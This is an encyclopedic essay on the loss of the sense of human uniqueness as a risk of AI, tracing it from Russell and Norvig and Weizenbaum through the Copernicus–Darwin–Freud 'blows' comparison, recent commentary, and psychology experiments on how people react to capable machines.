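# Loss of the sense of human uniqueness as a risk of successful AI

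## What Russell and Norvig claim, and Weizenbaum's argument behind it

The sense of human uniqueness is the belief that humans have some capacity or standing that nothing else has. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig list its loss among six risks of developing artificial intelligence (AI) in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. They took the worry from Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wrote one of the first conversational programs and later attacked his colleagues' view of human beings in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The risk concerns what people believe about themselves, so they could lose their sense of uniqueness even if humans remained unique. A machine could also match every human ability without most people feeling diminished.

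### The passage and its editions

The textbook's first edition (1995) closed with a short section titled "What If We Do Succeed?". The second edition (2003) added the list of six risks, in the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*. Russell and Norvig first recall technologies that caused unintended harm, such as the internal combustion engine, which polluted the air, and then name the problems they think AI adds. People might lose their jobs to automation, have too much or too little leisure, lose their sense of being unique, or lose some of their privacy rights. AI systems might leave nobody accountable for what happens, and success in AI might end the human race.

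In the third edition (2010), Russell and Norvig kept the loss of uniqueness third on their list of risks and replaced privacy with the use of AI towards undesirable ends. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a blog post about that edition, reports that the first five risks got one or two paragraphs each, while human extinction got three and a half pages. For the fourth edition (2020), they reorganized the ethics material around autonomous weapons, surveillance, fairness, transparency, the future of work, robot rights and safety. Jobs and privacy are still covered under these headings, but the sense of being unique no longer has its own.

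Russell and Norvig's short passage on uniqueness opens with Weizenbaum's claim that AI research makes it possible to think of humans as automata, an idea he believed would make people lose their autonomy or even their humanity. Russell and Norvig answer that the idea is much older than AI, since the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie proposed it in *L'homme machine* in 1748. They add that humanity has survived earlier blows to its sense of uniqueness from Copernicus and Darwin. But they conclude that widely successful AI may threaten the moral assumptions of this century at least as much as Darwin's theory threatened those of the nineteenth.

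The ending does not fit well with what comes before it. If people survived the shock of Darwin's theory, another of about the same size sounds bearable, but Russell and Norvig write "at least", which allows for a larger one. They also move from the sense of being unique to moral assumptions in general, which would be a much larger loss. "Survived" is also a low standard, because a society can survive a change in how its members see themselves and still be worse off for it.

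The point about La Mettrie is historically correct. Mechanism, the view that a human being, mind included, is a kind of machine, was seriously held, and dangerous to hold, long before computers. *A Philosophical Thinking Machine*, the introduction to a volume on AI and philosophy, traces it through René Descartes, who argued in 1637 that animals and human bodies are machines but made an exception for human reason. Descartes gave two signs for telling a machine from a person. A machine could never arrange words to answer sensibly whatever someone said to it, and it would fail outside the particular tasks its parts suited it for, whereas reason is a "universal instrument". La Mettrie dropped the exception for reason, which outraged readers so much that he had to flee the Netherlands, a normally tolerant place.

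But La Mettrie's having said it first proves little, because an idea that drives its author out of the country is not one that most people live by. He also had no machine that could do what Descartes had ruled out. Some automata of his time were strikingly lifelike, and Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck had about four hundred moving parts in its wings alone, but none could hold a conversation. Russell and Norvig describe a closer parallel elsewhere in their chapter. Chemists argued hotly over whether organic and inorganic chemistry could be united, until Friedrich Wöhler settled the question by making urea artificially. A working example can spread a view that argument alone had left in dispute, and a computer that converses is a working example of what Descartes thought impossible.

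### What Weizenbaum saw, and what he feared

Weizenbaum left Germany with his family in 1936 to escape the Nazis, as Rough Type's *Eliza's world* recounts, and worked on early mainframe computers before he joined MIT. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. He described its method in *A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication*. The program looks for a key word in the user's sentence. A decomposition rule for that word breaks the sentence into pieces, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from them. If the program finds no key word, it gives a stock remark. The rules are in a script that anyone can edit, and the best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum began the paper with the maxim "to explain is to explain away". He expected that the program would no longer seem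 to understand once readers had seen its rules.

Three reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide: people wanted to converse with the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. *Joe and Eliza*, in Invention & Technology, reports that some users sat at the terminal for hours and others refused to let him record what they had typed.

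These are anecdotes, and most of them show people overestimating a program rather than thinking less of people. Only the therapists' proposal bears on human self-image. In the book, Weizenbaum asked what therapists must believe about their own work if they could mistake so thin a parody of one interviewing technique for the real thing. He answered that they already saw the therapist as a processor of information who follows rules, so on his account ELIZA revealed their view rather than creating it.

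Weizenbaum had made the larger argument four years before the book, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), where he wrote that a technology's most important effects are indirect. His example was the microscope. It let people see microorganisms, which made possible the germ theory of disease and the idea of a continuous chain of life, and so Darwin's work. People came to see themselves in a way that no one could have foreseen when the microscope was invented. Weizenbaum thought the computer would also change how people saw themselves. But he thought it had so far taught us very little about human nature, so he expected this new view to go well beyond any evidence for it.

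Weizenbaum compared civilization to a patient in psychoanalysis. A patient normally denies a humiliating insight at first and rationalizes it later. One who embraces it immediately and rebuilds a whole life on it is in trouble. Weizenbaum thought people were doing this with the notion that the brain is "merely a meat machine" (a colleague's phrase), even though AI, the analyst in this comparison, had only coughed and had not yet offered an interpretation. In the same pages he mentioned Galileo, Darwin and Freud as sources of earlier discoveries that seemed to diminish man, so the textbook's appeal to history would not have surprised him. He was alarmed by how eagerly people were accepting the idea this time.

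Weizenbaum's main example was Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who had written that "a man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple" and that the apparent complexity of behaviour mostly reflects the complexity of the environment. Weizenbaum replied that if simple general laws account for the whole man, nobody can any longer understand him as an autonomous individual with deeply held values. The article is subtitled "How does one insult a machine?", and only someone with standing to lose can be insulted.

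Weizenbaum's claim goes too far as a logical argument. Russell and Norvig note in their discussion of free will that most philosophers think a purely physical mind calls for a more careful notion of freedom, and do not see free will as a threat to materialism. A person can accept that neurons obey laws and still hold people responsible for what they do. But the claim could be right as a forecast about attitudes, since people sometimes draw conclusions that do not follow.

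The book also distinguishes judgment from calculation. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, explains this as the difference between choosing and deciding. Deciding is a computation that can ultimately be programmed, while choosing draws on judgment, which includes non-numerical factors such as emotions. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* gives one of Weizenbaum's illustrations, from the Vietnam War. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel able to oppose it on moral grounds alone, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They had calculated competently but treated a choice as a technical problem.

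This harm does not depend on how clever machines become. Weizenbaum made that plainest in his defence of the book, *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), where he compared computer therapy with a professional habit of surgeons. A surgeon has to see the patient as an object while cutting, and after enough years, he wrote, many surgeons come to see everyone that way, "most importantly themselves". Therapy by machine would go further, however good the program was at therapy, because it would encourage the patient to see himself the same way.

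### Where the textbook narrows the argument

Russell and Norvig present the worry that successful AI might take away a feeling, people's sense that they are unique. Weizenbaum's worry was about conduct, and it applied even before AI succeeded. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, described the book in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as one about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. This objection is moral and does not depend on a limit to what computers can do. Weizenbaum wrote in the book that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He did think that this intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does. This is a kind of claim to human uniqueness that no test of performance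 could refute.

The textbook also traces the idea that humans are automata to AI research. La Mettrie's date is a good answer to anyone who believes that, because he wrote before AI research began, but Weizenbaum did not believe it. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he treated the computer as an amplifier of older pressures that were already pushing man towards "an ever more mechanistic image of himself". The 1972 article also treats the computer as only an extreme case of a technological way of thinking, not as the chief cause. La Mettrie's date therefore does not weaken Weizenbaum's argument, and if anything supports the part about older pressures.

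### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and led Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976 in "An Unreasonable Book". He took it to make five main points: that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans, that there are tasks nobody should program them to do, that science has given people a wrong view of life, that science is not the main source of knowledge, and that certain people and institutions are bad. He traced much of this to the politics of the New Left. None of the five points is about feeling unique. Weizenbaum accepted the second as a main point of his book, disowned the first, and restated the third. He wrote that science, like any other system of thought, impoverishes our view of life when people take it for the only legitimate perspective.

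McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed most directly about therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and that machine therapy would spread an image of being human that would do unacceptable harm to culture. He called this a belief, acknowledged that others might disagree, and proposed no way to test it. McCarthy's argument was stronger on that point, since he at least named an outcome that someone could measure. But a trial that tracks patients' symptoms would miss the alleged harm, because it wouldn't measure how therapy changes their idea of what a person is.

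McCarthy's deeper objection was that moral and philosophical thinking had never produced a model of man that plausibly connects human beliefs with the physical world. If he was right, a mechanistic model of man fills a gap, and people have less to lose than Weizenbaum feared. Weizenbaum asked whether any authentic model of man could do without moral and philosophical thinking. His last line was "no wonder we talk past one another," and neither question got an answer.

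### The dispute in 2026

Weizenbaum thought the computer had explained almost nothing about the mind, but a newer worry is that AI may explain a great deal. Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, argues in the Mindscape podcast episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026) that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, think in a more human-like way than we suppose. In an August 2026 article, "AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind" (mysterianism is the view that we cannot explain the mind), he wrote that models and people may have converged on some of the same principles of intelligent thought. If so, studying models may explain human capacities that were once utterly mysterious. Sripada suggested that we tend to feel awe at what is mysterious, so our awe at these capacities may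 not survive the explanation, and our understanding of ourselves could then shift suddenly.

The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, agrees about the science but disputes that it leads to disenchantment. A deflationary explanation shows that something is simpler than it looked. The standard example is ELIZA, whose conversation turns out to be a trick with key words. A non-deflationary explanation finds as much complexity underneath as there was on the surface. Neuroskeptic thinks researchers have found such complexity inside modern AI models, and expects the explanation of the human mind to be non-deflationary too.

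Neuroskeptic then set that argument aside as redundant. A few days earlier, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and mathematicians had responded with awe and anxiety. Neuroskeptic concluded that awe does not need mystery, since a machine holds no metaphysical mystery and had inspired awe anyway. The discarded argument was better, because the mathematicians were in awe of what the system did, and nobody can yet follow in detail how a large model arrives at such a proof. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of how people feel once they understand how a mechanism works, and even weaker evidence of how they would feel if the mechanism were their own.

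The post ends with a different threat, competition. Humans may no longer be the most intelligent beings in the universe, and Neuroskeptic expects that to be hard to accept. Either threat, explanation or competition, can arise without the other. A stronger machine, however it works, takes away the pride of someone who values being the most intelligent creature. But a person who values an inner life that no list of parts could capture has more to fear from a good explanation, even one that comes from a fairly weak machine.

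### The claim as four links

*A Philosophical Thinking Machine* states the common intuition that if we could build a machine with our mental capacities, we could not be as special as many of us would like to think. This intuition concerns whether humans are unique, which is separate from whether they feel unique and from human worth, the moral standing of a person. The feeling may change before or after the facts do. Hardly anyone concludes that a newborn baby counts for less because it cannot reason or converse. People who ground worth in something other than ability would have no reason to revise their view of it even if machines overtook them at everything. How many people hold such a view is an empirical question. Russell and Norvig's risk, in a form that evidence can test, requires four things to be true.

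1. People rest their standing on some special capacity. Descartes did, and he named language and general reason. Others have named mathematical insight, or consciousness, and some people may rest it on nothing of the kind.

2. Successful AI shows that capacity in a machine. This is easier to establish for capacities that consist in performance. Russell and Norvig separate weak AI, the thesis that machines can act as if they were intelligent, from strong AI, the thesis that such machines really think. A fluent conversation meets Descartes's first test. It does not settle whether anyone is at home, so a person who cares about consciousness can accept the performance and concede nothing.

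3. The belief then weakens. It might move to other ground instead. When some philosophers claimed that mathematics proves the human mind superior to any machine, Russell and Norvig replied that humans behaved intelligently for thousands of years before they invented mathematics, so it can hardly be central to intelligence. Anyone whom the Riemann proof troubles can now say the same. People may also just become unsure, which is the outcome the columnist Ross Douthat finds likeliest, according to *AI, the God Machine + the New York Times*.

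4. The weakening does harm. Weizenbaum expected people to treat themselves and one another as objects. The effect could also run the other way, since a strong belief in human uniqueness has had victims of its own: Descartes, who reserved thought for humans, held that a puppy that squeals when someone steps on its tail feels no pain.

Weizenbaum thought ELIZA did damage even though it had none of the capacities that anyone prizes in a human being. In his view, the harm required only that people be willing to believe a machine had captured something essential about them. If he was right, the harm could have begun in the 1960s, and progress in AI since then is a poor measure of it.

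## The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin

When Russell and Norvig wrote that humanity had survived Copernicus and Darwin, they repeated a comparison more than a century old. It is a decentering argument, which claims that a scientific or technical advance removes humans from a privileged place. Writers now present these advances as a series of blows to human pride and add their own candidate at the end. The people who started the series were not trying to show that humans would cope with the next blow.

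### Where the series comes from

On 25 January 1883 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond read a short obituary of Darwin to the academy of sciences in Berlin, with the Prussian royal family in the audience. "Darwin seems to me to be the Copernicus of the organic world," he said. Just as Copernicus had moved the earth from the centre of the cosmos, Darwin had moved man from the centre of nature. The comparison was probably not his own. Finkelstein (2019), in *Haeckel and du Bois-Reymond*, thinks he took it from Darwin's ally Thomas Henry Huxley or from a lecture in Vienna by Oskar Schmidt. But his version caused an uproar. One newspaper called the speech treasonous, critics sent him his own photograph with "Look at this ape!" on the back, and the Prussian parliament argued about the speech for two days.

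Finkelstein's explanation for this is largely political, although it looks like wounded pride. The Catholic Church in Germany had just come through the anticlerical laws of the 1870s, and conservatives feared a large socialist party. Du Bois-Reymond described a nature without fixed order or natural ranks, which sounded to these critics like a case for anarchy. One newspaper called the obituary little better than a warrant for revolutionaries to arm themselves with bombs and gasoline. Because the critics were defending a moral and social order, the episode is better evidence about what Russell and Norvig call moral assumptions than about anyone's sense of being unique.

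Du Bois-Reymond also supplied something like the reassuring half of the comparison. He ended by contrasting the Inquisition, which persecuted the followers of Copernicus, with Darwin's grave in Westminster Abbey near Newton's. But he meant that science had beaten superstition, not that people had recovered from a loss. He also did not think science would explain everything about human beings, and in 1872 he had told a congress of German scientists and physicians that it could not explain consciousness.

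The best-known version comes from a 1917 essay by Sigmund Freud. Its English translation, *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (Freud, 1920), describes three wounds that science had dealt to mankind's self-love. People had taken the earth's central position as a sign of its dominance, until the work of Copernicus won general acceptance. They had also seen a gulf between themselves and the animals, until Darwin closed it. The third wound, which Freud considered the most painful, came from psychoanalysis, which taught that much of mental life is unconscious, so that the ego "is not master in its own house". Freud admitted that philosophers, above all Arthur Schopenhauer, had recognized unconscious mental processes before him, but he thought psychoanalysis had proved they exist with material that touches everyone personally.

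Freud was trying to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis. Behrens Science Museum's blog post *The Fourth Humiliation* (2026) points out that his explanation both put him next to Copernicus and Darwin and turned his critics' objections into symptoms of hurt pride. But a theory can hurt people's pride and still be false. The post later treats doubts about AI in a similar way, suggesting that much of people's certainty that machines don't really understand comes from fear of losing their superiority. That may be true of many who hold this view, but it has no bearing on whether machines understand.

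In a less famous part of his essay that is more useful here, Freud wrote that he thought the gulf between humans and animals was a late invention. He wrote that children see no such gulf, and neither did peoples who traced their descent from an animal ancestor. His anthropology was crude, and his evidence from fairy tales and totems is thin. But if he was even roughly right, the sense of human uniqueness is a belief that only some cultures acquired.

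### Computing takes the next place

In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), the MIT historian Bruce Mazlish argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each refuted a supposed break between humans and the rest of the world, but that people still believed in a fourth, between humans and machines. In his view, people differ from machines only in degree. According to the Publishers Weekly review, he predicted that we would soon stop thinking of ourselves as separate from machines, and that people who were growing more mechanical in body and mind might turn into something like a new species, *Homo comboticus*. The Kirkus reviewer found the book interesting but unconvincing. Mazlish's prediction about belief was at least premature, since many people still insist on the separation more than thirty years later.

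The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the same step the fourth revolution, a phrase he was already using in *The Information Society and Its Philosophy* (2009). The philosopher John Searle reviewed his later book on the subject and credited the revolution to Floridi. Floridi (2014) replied that he had explicitly attributed it to Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing. In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, Floridi concludes that humans might be informational organisms, or "inforgs", that share an environment made of information with engineered artefacts not so dramatically different from them. He calls this "humbling, but also exciting".

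So both of the men who put computing on the list thought people were correcting a mistake about themselves, and neither presented the change mainly as a danger. Floridi's revolution also hardly depends on how capable AI becomes, because people could have concluded that they are informational organisms as soon as they understood Turing's work, though few did. Freud dated the first blow from the general recognition of Copernicus's theory rather than its publication, and by that standard Floridi's revolution had not yet reached most people when he announced it.

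### Did the first two blows land?

In "The Great Copernican Cliché" (2001), the literary historian Dennis Danielson disputed the usual story's assumption that the centre of the universe was a place of honour. In the physics that Europe inherited from Aristotle, heavy matter sinks to the centre, so the earth lay at the bottom of the cosmos, where things change and decay, while the heavens above were perfect. Dante put hell in the middle of the earth. Galileo, arguing for Copernicus, denied that the earth was the place where the filth of the universe collects and said that it shone like the other planets. On this evidence, moving the earth into the heavens could be seen as raising its status.

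Danielson's point damages Freud's version, since Freud took the central position as a sign of dominance, but it does not show that people lost nothing. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky (1971), in *Darwin Versus Copernicus*, described the old cosmos in a similar way, with hell inside the earth and God above, but added that people believed it had been made for them. They could believe this even if their place in the cosmos was a low one. They could still lose that sense of purpose, but it took much more than a new arrangement of the planets to remove it.

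Dobzhansky blamed the loss on mechanism, the view that the universe is a machine that runs by fixed laws. He thought human smallness never really mattered. Newton and his successors established the mechanical view of the universe, and others extended it to man. God became "an absentee landlord" to whom nobody could usefully pray. If everything that happens follows from the positions and speeds of particles, nothing new can occur and human effort changes nothing. Dobzhansky still saw the effects in his own time, in an artist's argument that a junk heap deserves as much admiration as the Venus de Milo because both are matter in arbitrary shapes.

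The title sets Darwin *against* Copernicus because Dobzhansky thought the theory of evolution repaired much of this damage. In his view, the universe is a process that produces real novelties, including life and then humanity. He also thought evolution was so unlikely to take the same path twice that humans are almost certainly alone, and they are the only creatures who have discovered that evolution is happening. Their history on a small planet may therefore have cosmic importance.

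Du Bois-Reymond had read the same theory and concluded nearly the opposite, that natural selection destroyed both purpose and progress. The disagreement suggests that a scientific theory does not by itself determine how it changes people's view of themselves. In *How Science has Shifted Our Sense of Identity*, the historian of science Nathaniel Comfort (2019) notes a similar split in England, where humanity's demotion troubled Darwin but not Huxley. Huxley's picture of marching skeletons put the human at the head of the line, so a reader could accept descent from apes and still feel superior to them.

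The fact that "humanity survived" shows little more than that people can accept a moving earth and an animal ancestry and carry on, though someone in 1600 or 1860 might have doubted even that. Two or three cases are a small sample, and not a random one, because the people who drew up the list chose discoveries that their own societies had absorbed. The list leaves out peoples whose picture of the world collapsed after a foreign conquest, although conquest also harmed them in other ways. Nobody measured the damage the listed discoveries did, either. Dobzhansky quotes Pascal, who was frightened by the "eternal silence" of infinite space, but one man's fear cannot show how people in the seventeenth century generally felt.

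### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Copernicus and Darwin reported facts about where humans are and where they came from, and no law could have changed those facts. AI, by contrast, is something people build, and they can decline to build it. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* calls for limiting the spread of AI that competes with human authors and artists, and for ending the pursuit of superintelligence. But the essay also describes AI as having already changed the place of human beings in the cosmos, a change its proposal could not fully reverse. A ban could spare people the daily experience of losing to a machine, but it could not make them forget that a machine can write a good essay.

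Unlike Darwin's theory, AI competes with people by taking over their work, so they encounter it on the job. In May 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff at the AI company Anthropic, published an essay about this. In *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*, Weiss (2025) presented it as an account of "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced". In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025), Balwit writes that she had prided herself on writing 2,000 words an hour, until Anthropic's model Claude made the skill obsolete. She still wrote better than the models but expected them to overtake her soon. Each time she used Claude at work, she was humbled by how easily it did what had made her feel "uniquely valuable".

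Balwit's account is honest and specific. She could write unusually quickly, her colleagues needed that skill, and the model made it no longer scarce. That is not quite the loss of a belief about humanity. A weaver could have said something similar about a power loom without concluding anything about the species. Many such losses would lead to an identity crisis for humanity only if people saw the skills as part of what makes them human. Cowen and Balwit do raise that larger question. In *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human*, Rainie (2025) quotes them asking, "What exactly is special about our minds?"

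The most important difference is that AI encroaches on the capacities that people relied on after Darwin to set humans apart. Dobzhansky, for example, gave up the idea of a separate creation and based human distinction on culture, knowledge and self-awareness. A machine that produces scientific knowledge and works of culture makes knowledge and culture less distinctively human, although producing them does not show that the machine is aware of anything. Will Rinehart's *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled* (2026) describes how this can feel. A person reads a machine's essay that could pass for a thoughtful human's, and then cannot say how they differ from the machine.

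In *The Third Humbling of Humanity*, the writer Yascha Mounk bases his argument on creative work. He drops Freud's own blow from the list, because later research discredited much of Freud's theory and because the unconscious is not comparable to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin. That makes AI the third humbling, and possibly the most severe. Mounk begins with a poll on the social network X in which readers chose among four translations of a passage from the *Odyssey*. The version by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got more than twice as many votes as the best-placed human translation. A straw poll on one passage is weak evidence about translation, but his argument does not need much more. He thinks the challenge comes from what AI can produce and not from how it does so, just as nobody denies Shakespeare's intelligence on the grounds that his sonnets were the product of neurons.

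Mounk thinks human writers may keep one advantage. Writing is communication, and readers may always prefer a poem they believe a person wrote, because it puts them in touch with another mind. He then asks whether writers will still find the work meaningful when a machine does it better and faster. This worry is about writers' motivation, and it could be justified even if every reader still preferred human authors.

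Antje Jackelén (2025), in *Freud would have called AI a 'narcissistic insult' to humanity*, is more hopeful. Jackelén, a theologian, counts AI as the fourth insult, an intellectual one, and says that humanity has coped "quite well" with the first three, though she offers no evidence. Her article, which also appeared as Worldcrunch's *AI on the Couch*, considers ways to make the insult easier to accept. People could call the technology "co-intelligence", deny that it grasps meaning, or divide intelligence into several kinds and keep the artistic, personal and moral ones for themselves. Jackelén sees a weakness in all of these, which is that AI may become so fast and capable that its users stop caring whether it works differently from a human mind. She ends by recommending human qualities such as relationality, transcendence, fallibility and responsibility. Fallibility is an odd choice, since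 AI also makes mistakes. Responsibility is a better one, because it concerns who must answer for an action rather than who performs it best.

Other writers expect the blow to go further. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr, in *Who Are You, AI?*, call AI a potential "metaphysical humiliation" that casts doubt on human uniqueness in reason, freedom and moral standing. These are separate issues. AI can show that humans are not alone in reasoning well, but whether this changes anyone's moral standing depends on whether that standing rested on reasoning.

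### Whether worth depends on winning

The most direct answer to the whole series is that human worth never rested on outperforming anyone. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, makes a version of this argument in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). At a conference in September 2023, she challenged the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio over his warnings about "superhuman" AI. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. "Aren't *we* more than that?" she said. Vallor agreed with Bengio that powerful, unreliable systems are dangerous and that governments urgently need to control them. She objected to the word "superhuman" because she thinks it hides what people value in being human and encourages them to devalue their own agency. Like Weizenbaum, she sees a danger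 that people may come to accept a reduced description of human beings, even if the machine does not merit the comparison.

Ordinary life gives the answer a lot of support, since almost everyone is worse than somebody else at almost everything and few people conclude that they matter less. But Vallor's version still relies on a difference between humans and machines. She thinks the comparison fails in large part because, she writes, AI lacks consciousness and feeling and is "dark inside". This moves human uniqueness from performance to inner life, so a machine that could feel would refute her view, though the gains in performance since 2024 do not.

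A stronger reply is that human worth does not depend on uniqueness. Pain is bad for the person who feels it, and it is no less bad because dogs feel pain too. Likewise, a conscious machine would be one more being whose interests count, and human interests would count as much as before. If this is right, people could lose the sense of human uniqueness and still have no reason to think less of human worth.

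This seems correct as an argument about worth, but the risk is about what people believe and do. Someone who has always grounded human dignity in intelligence may not find the argument persuasive, or may never hear it. Employers pay for performance, so a person can have full moral worth and no job. The reply also gives Mounk's writers no reason to keep writing. Jackelén's own example is a harder case, in which she imagines that she has a massive fear of death, that her partner is too affected to help, and that her AI assistant gives advice she experiences as caring. She has turned to something other than her partner for comfort, even though her partner's worth has not changed.

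## What experiments show when people meet capable machines

Even if human worth does not depend on being unique, people may think less of one another after they meet a capable machine. Psychologists typically test this by showing some participants an impressive machine, or an article about one, showing the others something less impressive, and then asking everyone the same questions about human beings. The differences are mostly small and vary in direction.

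### Humans as a group with a rival

Most of these experiments draw on social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to and define those groups against others. This can happen even when the groups are arbitrary. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) cites experiments in which researchers sorted strangers into groups by tossing a coin, and the strangers then gave more money to members of their own group. Distinctiveness threat is the discomfort people feel when the line between their own group and another blurs.

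Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten applied this idea to robots in 2016, treating a robot's human-like appearance as the source of the threat. In 2017, Złotowski and colleagues looked at behaviour instead, and found that when they described a robot as autonomous, participants saw more threat to human uniqueness, safety and resources, and supported halting robotics research more strongly (described in Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*).

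A group under this kind of threat can compete with its rival, or its members can leave. People cannot leave humanity, and competing with AI looks less promising every year. The group can also change the standard of comparison so that the rival's strengths matter less, which social psychologists call social creativity.

### Changing what counts as human

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go, Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing it often seemed defensive and steered the talk towards what AI could not yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the two then listed twenty human attributes, ten they thought people share with AI (such as using logic, using language and remembering things) and ten they thought distinctively human (such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling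 love). In a survey of 200 people, respondents rated humans above AI on all twenty, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the rest.

About 800 other people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, and found it again when they only told participants that AI was improving.

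The researchers had also expected people who read about AI to rate logic and language as less essential to humans, but readers did not. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. Russell and Norvig's risk requires the belief in human uniqueness to weaken as AI advances (the third of the four links), but in these experiments people strengthened that belief. That need not have been defensive, because someone who has just read about AI may answer a question about what is essential to humans as if it asked how humans differ from AI.

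Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found that abilities people share with machines can come to seem less important to being human. Their three experiments, with 920 people in China, used a common account in which people judge minds by their agency, the capacity to think and act, and their experience, the capacity to feel. People have tended to see agency as what sets them apart from other animals and experience as what sets them apart from robots. A machine with a lot of agency therefore makes agency less distinctively human but does not affect experience.

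In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 240 participants into three equal groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. The control group read nothing. To check whether the texts had worked, the researchers asked everyone to rate how far robots possess seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.18 in the group that read about advanced robots, 4.41 in the control group and 3.06 in the group that read about primitive ones.

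Participants then rated seven such abilities on a different scale, from 1 for "more essential for robots" to 7 for "more essential for humans". The group that had read about advanced robots averaged 4.65, compared with 5.01 for the control group and 5.20 for the group that had read about primitive robots. The difference between the advanced-robot group and the control group was 0.46 times the typical spread of individual answers, a measure called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

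The wording of the second scale makes this result hard to interpret. Someone who has just read that robots plan and converse well may move towards the robot end because planning now seems essential to robots, without thinking it less essential to people. Santoro and Monin asked only about being human, and saw no drop. Xu and colleagues instead think the results conflict because earlier researchers used abilities that people had long seen machines share, such as computation and detecting sounds. But Santoro and Monin's list also included language, logic and communication, so this can be only part of the explanation.

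In the second experiment, with 350 people, the researchers added three questions about distinctiveness threat, adapted from Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten. One asked whether the differences between machines and humans "have become increasingly flimsy". People who had read about advanced robots agreed much more (d = 0.84). Agency again seemed less important to them, while the importance of experience did not change. But threat accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on agency, judging by the coefficients Xu and colleagues report. The questions also ask whether the boundary has blurred, not whether this bothers anyone, so agreement may reflect observation more than discomfort.

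In the third experiment, some participants were told that robots' behaviour is enough to show human-like agency, and others were told that it is not, because the underlying mechanisms differ. The two groups' scores on the threat questions differed greatly (d = 1.39). Their ratings of the importance of agency differed just enough to be statistically significant, and threat explained only about 1 percent of the variation in those ratings.

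So people seem to keep believing that humans are special but change their reasons, and they could run out of reasons. Xu and colleagues warn that this strategy may stop working if robots can fully emulate human characteristics, and that people may then turn hostile to the technology. Some of Santoro and Monin's ten distinctive attributes already look less secure than others. A chatbot can be funny, and many users would say it has a personality, but far fewer would say it feels love.

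### Seeing people as more like machines

Weizenbaum feared that people would come to treat one another as objects. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, ran five studies that come close to testing this. They expected the effect to occur even when machines did not hurt people's pride. The mechanism they proposed is assimilation, in which a judgment about a category shifts towards an example someone has just thought about. For instance, people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one involved in a scandal. Kim and McGill argued that a machine with apparent feelings can similarly affect how people see human beings. Because people still credit the machine with less of a mind than a person has, thinking about it would lower their view of people.

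In the first study, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They also gave more support to three plans for managing workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement with a wristband. Average support on a seven-point scale was 3.04 in the dance group and 2.64 in the parkour group (d = 0.38), so both groups leaned against the plans.

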